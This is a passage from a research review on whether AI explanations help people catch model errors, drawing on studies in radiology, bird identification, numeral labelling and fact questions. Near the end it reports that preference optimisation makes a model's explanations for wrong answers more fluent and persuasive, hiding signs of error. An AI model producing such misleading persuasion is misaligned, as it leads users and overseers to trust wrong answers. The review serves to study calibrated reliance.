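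Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which makes the comparison fairer. They called anyone "deferential" who never gave a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. This was more common among students than physicians, by about seven percentage points ($p = .037$). But each person saw only two or three wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and so count as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects how hard the cases were for each group.

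The physicians were also less resilient when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. Among those who read written reasons, this order raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, more than with any other display. The reasons may be less persuasive to a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis.

General medical training may not be enough to keep people from accepting a model's errors. Kayser and colleagues' participants could all read an X-ray to some extent, and written explanations still led them to accept more errors. RT Medical, a radiology software company, describes a 2026 study by Taehee Lee and colleagues in which ten readers interpreted chest images with a language model's help. When the model gave a well-written explanation of a wrong diagnosis, readers who specialised in that kind of imaging resisted it and the others accepted it.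 The result is only suggestive with so few readers, but it fits the idea that knowledge of the particular task is what helps.

### Confidence that tracks accuracy

Written reasons did seem to help the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with the reasons and 0.084 without the AI, a significant difference ($p = .018$). When the AI was wrong, confidence also tracked accuracy better with the reasons than with the other displays. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians were wary of the language model and so thought harder about what it had written.

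If this is right, it's the opposite of false confidence. A doctor who is more confident when right and less confident when wrong knows when to ask for a second opinion, even if their accuracy hasn't improved. The written reasons had the reverse effect on the public when the AI was wrong, and their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy.

The evidence is thin, however. The reported $p$-value implies that the correlation of 0.494 rests on only about 26 data points, in which case the true value could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.74. A correlation also doesn't measure whether people are too confident overall, since it would stay the same if every physician became 20 points more confident.

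Overall confidence rose by about 3.5 points with written reasons and 2.8 with heatmaps. It did not rise significantly with the prediction alone, which improved accuracy most. The written reasons may therefore have made physicians better at judging which of their answers were more likely to be right, while also making them a little too confident in all of them.

### Reasoning step by step

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made doctors more accurate. In the experiment, 101 radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and three other groups saw different kinds of output from GPT-4.

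| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly different from zero. It was also 7.2 points larger than the gain from a diagnosis with little explanation ($p = .040$). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

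Part of the advantage may come from better advice. Of 20 cases, GPT-4 got one more right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a short answer, and three more than when it ranked five diagnoses. One patient had a melanoma that had spread from her eye. GPT-4 identified it in the step-by-step version, but in the ranked version it put metastatic carcinoma first and left melanoma off the list. A radiologist who copied the first diagnosis would have been right only with the step-by-step version.

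The 7.2-point lead also shrinks to 2.5 points after adjusting for how long the radiologists took and for the length of both GPT-4's output and the radiologists' answers. That adjustment may be too strict, since a good explanation could work by making doctors take longer. Still, the estimated benefit depends a lot on the analysis used.

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary of the experiment, reports that the ranked list increased the risk that radiologists would follow wrong suggestions. This is the format one would most expect to encourage caution, because it shows what else the diagnosis could be. The eye case suggests a possible reason for the result. GPT-4 gave an argument against each of the four lower-ranked diagnoses, so the list mostly supported metastatic carcinoma even though it appeared to leave the question open.

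## Why a list of attributes can warn or persuade

Showing people attributes helped them catch wrong labels on emails (68% against 55% with the label alone). But in the study by Gallée and colleagues, radiologists tended to trust a model's wrong outputs more when they saw its attribute scores. Results are just as mixed for other kinds of explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy on the RAVEN visual puzzles, compared with the AI's answer alone. On another task, people who saw explanations accepted the most right answers and recovered from the most wrong ones.

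Much of this variation could depend on whether the reader can check the attributes, whether they rule out other labels, how many there are, and whether they contradict each other. Each of these affects how often the attributes look wrong when the label is wrong. No experiment has varied all four together, so the evidence comes from separate studies, some of which used examples or written reasons instead of attributes.

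### How much an explanation should change someone's mind

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a reader knows this. Before seeing an explanation, the reader should be 80% sure of any label. Let $s_R$ be the share of right labels that come with a supportive explanation, and $s_W$ the same share for wrong labels. After seeing a supportive explanation, the reader should believe the label with probability

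$$\frac{0.8\,s_R}{0.8\,s_R + 0.2\,s_W}.$$

If $s_R = s_W$, the two cancel and the answer is still 80%, however convincing the explanation sounds. Attribute lists can easily have this problem. In a concept bottleneck model, the attributes add up to the label whether it is right or wrong. If a reader becomes more confident just because the attributes fit the label, the added confidence is false.

To learn something, the reader needs a sign that appears more often with wrong labels. Suppose the reader compares the attributes with the photograph and finds a visible mismatch, such as stripes that the bird doesn't have, for 10% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 labels, the numbers are:

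| | Label right | Label wrong | Belief that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 8 | 10 | 8/18 = 44% |
| No mismatch | 72 | 10 | 72/82 = 88% |

A reader who has to accept or reject every label gains little from knowing which ones have a mismatch. Rejecting the 18 labels with a mismatch gives 82 correct decisions, compared with 80 for accepting everything. The gain is much larger if the reader can say "cannot tell" and each wrong answer cancels three correct ones ($\lambda = 3$). Accepting a label then improves the expected score only if the label is more than 75% likely to be correct. The reader should therefore accept the labels without a mismatch, 88% of which are correct, and say "cannot tell" for those with one, 44% of which are correct. This raises the score from $80 - 3 \times 20 = 20$ to $72 - 3 \times 10 = 42$.

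Even this ideal reader becomes more confident in ten of the 20 wrong labels, because those ten show no mismatch. So an explanation that makes people surer of some wrong labels hasn't necessarily misled them. Their confidence is justified if about 88% of the labels they feel that sure about are right.

This assumes that the reader looks at the photograph and can see any mismatch. Someone who doesn't look learns nothing from finding no mismatch and should stay at 80%. Someone who notices only half of the mismatches should rise to about 84% when they find none. But people may glance at a tidy list, see nothing wrong and feel 88% sure anyway. Readers also need some idea of how often mismatches occur with right and wrong labels, which most have no way of knowing.

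Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved a limit on what an explanation can add. Let $R$ be the average score of an ideal reasoner who makes the best possible use of the available information. If a program computes the explanation $Z$ from the input $X$ and the model's label $\hat{Y}$, then

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

The explanation adds no information, because everything in it was already in the input and the label. An ideal reasoner would have noticed the plain chest and known what it meant without a list. Explanations can therefore only help people who would otherwise miss or misread something in the input. That describes most people, so explanations can still be useful, but they work by changing what people notice.

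Guo and colleagues also estimated how much information explanations carry on their own, using medical records and chest X-rays. Seeing the patient's data improved the ideal reasoner's score by about 25%. Seeing only an explanation improved it much less for all four kinds they tested, which included similar examples and LIME, so even an ideal reasoner would still need the data.

### Whether the reader can check the attributes

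Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and people seem to weigh that effort against what they could gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Their over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money they could earn. The researchers suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit from explanations partly because those explanations didn't make checking easy enough.

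An explanation may also not help people much if they can check the answer without it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge a language model's answers to competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The difference is about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, so it could easily be chance.

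The researchers gave the same task to three language models. The explanations raised the models' accuracy from 55% to 85% when they had to judge immediately, without reasoning, but only from 85% to 91% when they could reason first.

People who know little about a subject are the easiest to mislead, though they might seem to be in the same position as those models. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at sorting birds. In a similar experiment on architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse later, without the AI.

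A mismatch between the attributes and the label is a useful warning only if it rarely appears when the label is correct, which requires reliable attribute detectors. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that attributes are often harder for a model to recognise than the classes they explain. The median detection score, adjusted for rarity, was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. In another dataset, a toilet, a shower and a bathtub were harder to recognise than a bathroom.

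Poor attribute detectors also produce mismatches when the label is right. If 40% of right labels had a mismatch instead of 10%, and 50% of wrong labels still had one, finding a mismatch should lower a reader's confidence that the label is right only from 80% to 76%. Out of 100 labels, a reader who rejected all those with a mismatch would reject 32 right labels and ten wrong ones.

It also helps if the explanation shows where to look. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app tended to prefer explanations that drew boxes around the relevant parts of their own photograph over lists that only named those parts. This preference doesn't show that the boxes helped them catch more errors, but a box does save users from searching for the feature.

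### Whether the attributes rule out other labels

A reader can confirm every attribute on a list and still accept the wrong label, because another class may have the same attributes. Suppose a reader thinks a bird is equally likely to be a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow, and that 90% of Savannah sparrows and 80% of Le Conte's have a white throat (these figures are invented). Seeing a white throat should raise the reader's belief in "Savannah" only to $0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)$, or 53%. If 90% of Savannah sparrows and 10% of Le Conte's have a striped chest, seeing stripes instead should raise it to 90%. He and colleagues designed their contrastiveness scores to identify written explanations that, like the white throat, describe attributes also common in another class.

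In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with a system that labelled photographs of 200 bird species. One group of 33 people saw five photographs of the species the system had chosen. Another group of 27 saw one photograph of each of the five species that the system's classifier ranked as most likely. Each person judged whether 30 of the system's labels were right, and about half were wrong. The last column gives the discrimination measure $d'$, calculated from the reported percentages.

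| Examples shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All judgements correct | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen species only | 91.0% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 0.58 |
| Five likely species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% | 0.82 |

People who saw only the species the system chose accepted most of its wrong labels, because a bird that the system mistakes for a Caspian tern usually looks a lot like one. Seeing the alternatives lowered acceptance of wrong labels by 27 percentage points, but it also lowered acceptance of correct labels by 11 points.

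This seems to have been partly caution and partly distrust. People became better at telling right labels from wrong ones by this measure, but the improvement in $d'$ is small enough to be chance ($p$ is about .08, even before allowing for differences between people). The change in their general willingness to accept labels was much larger and clearer. Part of the ten-point gain in accuracy may also come from the mix of labels. The percentages imply that about 47% of the labels the first group saw were right, compared with 50% for the second group. With an even split for both, the gain would be about eight points.

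Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. The system in this study correctly labeled 88.6% of its test photographs. If people behaved the same way with a representative sample of those photographs, seeing the five species would help them catch about three more errors per 100 birds but would also make them reject about ten more correct labels. Their overall accuracy would fall from 83% to 76%. Showing the five species would raise accuracy only if the system were right less than about 71% of the time. It could still be worth doing if rejecting a label just means that an expert takes a second look, or if accepting a wrong label does serious harm.

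Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, found a way to make wrong labels look less convincing without showing any alternatives. They asked 98 native English speakers to judge a model's labels for handwritten numerals in Kannada, an Indian script. Everyone saw each numeral with three examples of the number the model had chosen, and rated how correct the label was from 1 to 5. Half of the 36 labels were wrong.

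One group saw the three examples that the model treated as most similar to the numeral. This common method has a drawback when the label is wrong. If the model mislabels a 4 as another number, for example, the examples will be the oddest versions of that number, the ones that look like a 4. The other group saw typical examples. To find them, the researchers made an average image of each number, identified the regions that most influenced the model, and picked the examples closest to the average in those regions.

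| | Most similar examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per numeral | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People who saw typical examples rated wrong labels as less correct and right labels as about equally correct ($p = .003$ for the difference between the two effects), so they were more cautious about wrong labels without distrusting right ones. The correct and incorrect judgements don't add up to 100%, presumably because the rest were ratings in the middle of the scale. If so, doubtful answers made up 13% or 14% in both groups, and people improved by judging more labels correctly rather than by hesitating more.

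The two groups didn't differ in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the examples. Both rated the examples much less helpful when the label was wrong, even though typical examples helped most in those cases. The study had no group without examples, so it can't show whether the most similar examples did harm or just failed to help. Kannada numerals are clean, simple shapes that anyone can compare, so the method may work less well on photographs.

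The same idea could apply to attribute lists. Listing what the model found in a bird is like showing the most similar examples, because both draw attention to what the bird shares with the chosen species. A list of that species' typical features would include the stripes that this bird lacks. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of list.

### How many attributes there are

A longer list gives the reader more chances to catch a wrong label, but also more false alarms. In the earlier example, a mismatch appears with 10% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones. Suppose that this mismatch always involves one attribute, the striped chest, and that the list also includes five others, each of which the model gets wrong 10% of the time whether or not the label is right. If the mismatches are independent, the reader will find at least one for $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%, of right labels and $1 - 0.5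 \times 0.9^5$, or 70%, of wrong ones.

| | Belief after a mismatch | Belief after no mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 44% | 88% |
| Six attributes | 73% | 88% |

The five extra attributes make the warning much weaker, while a list without a mismatch is as reassuring as before. The warning would be just as strong for a reader who knew that only the stripes mattered, but a beginner has no reason to give the stripes more weight than the other five attributes.

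People also become worse at checking attributes as the list grows. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 online workers photographs of scenes and asked them to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 listed attributes were present. The screen turned these marks into scores for four possible labels, and participants chose the label they thought the model had given. One group saw example pictures for each label instead.

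| Explanation | Attributes present that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's label predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the attribute lists, the last column shows how often the model's label scored highest. The researchers chose photographs for which marking every attribute correctly would always have given the model's label, so every failure came from attributes that people had misjudged. People took more than twice as long with 32 attributes as with eight, and did no better. When told how much accuracy each length would give, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 attributes and only 6% chose 64, whereas many published methods use hundreds.

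This test measured forward simulation, but readers who miss attributes would also find it harder to catch a model's errors. Suppose a list correctly names three attributes, and the reader misses each one 28% of the time, as people did with the shortest list. If the misses are independent, the reader will miss at least one of the three about 63% of the time, and might wrongly blame the model. People may do better when they know which attributes the model claims to have found, since the participants in this test had to judge every attribute themselves.

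When everything is in writing, longer explanations seem to slow people down more than they reduce accuracy. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check whether one followed from the rules, or judge whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task.

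Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took, though this was clearly significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept added about six seconds. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer with rules that defined a concept and then referred to it by name than with rules that spelled it out each time. An attribute such as "striped chest" may therefore be easier to use than a technical term the reader has to look up.

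None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and had excluded those who struggled with the practice questions. People in a hurry might skip checking to save the extra time. That would fit the maze experiments and the information overload that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected when people missed a model's pricing mistakes.

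### Whether the attributes contradict each other

A contradiction between the attributes and the label is a warning that people can notice without looking at the input. For example, two boxes might point to Le Conte's sparrow while the label below them is "Savannah".

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions in written explanations. They asked 308 people to answer eight factual questions each with the help of a simulated AI, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

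| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Reliance rose 11 points when the AI was right but less than five when it was wrong, so people's overall accuracy rose slightly. The smaller increase, taken alone, could be due to chance. More worryingly, when the AI was wrong, an explanation raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7, although slightly fewer of those answers were correct.

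Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So the contradictions seem mostly to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect, but people still accepted most of these answers.

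The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, and there were only three, so something else about those questions could have made people doubtful. But the counts show that consistency can be weak evidence that an answer is right. If a quarter of wrong answers and no right answers come with a contradiction, anyone who finds one should reject the answer. A consistent explanation should raise confidence in the answer only from 50% to 57%, because nine of the 12 wrong answers also had consistent explanations.

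Sources were the only addition that clearly made people more cautious. People who saw sources without an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they clicked a link, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of person who clicks. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and bad ones might only have made the AI look more reliable.

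In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and short story was morally acceptable, along with the AI's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. People said whether it contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the AI with similar cases.

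| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The more people agreed with the AI's verdict, the more they trusted it (a correlation of 0.82). Park and colleagues call agreement the dominant influence on trust, but the correlation can't establish this, since trusting the AI might also lead people to agree with it. People who agreed more also reported fewer errors, though the researchers note that this doesn't show that agreeing makes people less attentive. People who missed a flaw trusted the AI about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99).

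People reported errors in 50% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and in 41% when it used words such as "definitely", so confident wording seems to have hidden flaws. Their overall trust in the AI was about the same either way.

We can use these detection rates to estimate how much a reader could learn from noticing a flaw. Suppose again that a model is right 80% of the time, and that its reasoning is sound whenever it is right and flawed whenever it is wrong. This is a big simplification, since a right answer can have bad reasoning. If the flaws are all contradictions, someone who thinks they have found an error should be 47% sure that the answer is right, and someone who finds none should be 92% sure. If the flaws are all missing steps, the figures are 61% and 85%. The warning is weaker for missing steps because people overlook most of them and also report some errors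 that aren't there.

Missing steps were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six AI models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Warren and colleagues raise a similar concern that a fact-checking explanation that quotes only the convenient evidence could be very persuasive, especially if the documents are long. An attribute list that leaves out the plain chest could persuade in the same way, because no two items on it conflict.

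Training may make wrong answers harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues had language models judge another model's answers to school maths problems at several stages of its training. Before preference optimisation, a stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, seeing explanations led the judges to catch 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without one. Afterwards, they caught 60%. The researchers suggest that this stage makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, which removes some of the signs of error.

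The researchers then tried to make the errors visible again. For maths, this worked when the model compared its answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation in light of any disagreements. A single explanation can be consistent and still be wrong, but several attempts are less likely to agree on the same mistake. Changing the style of the explanations didn't help, and neither did adding well-calibrated statements of confidence.
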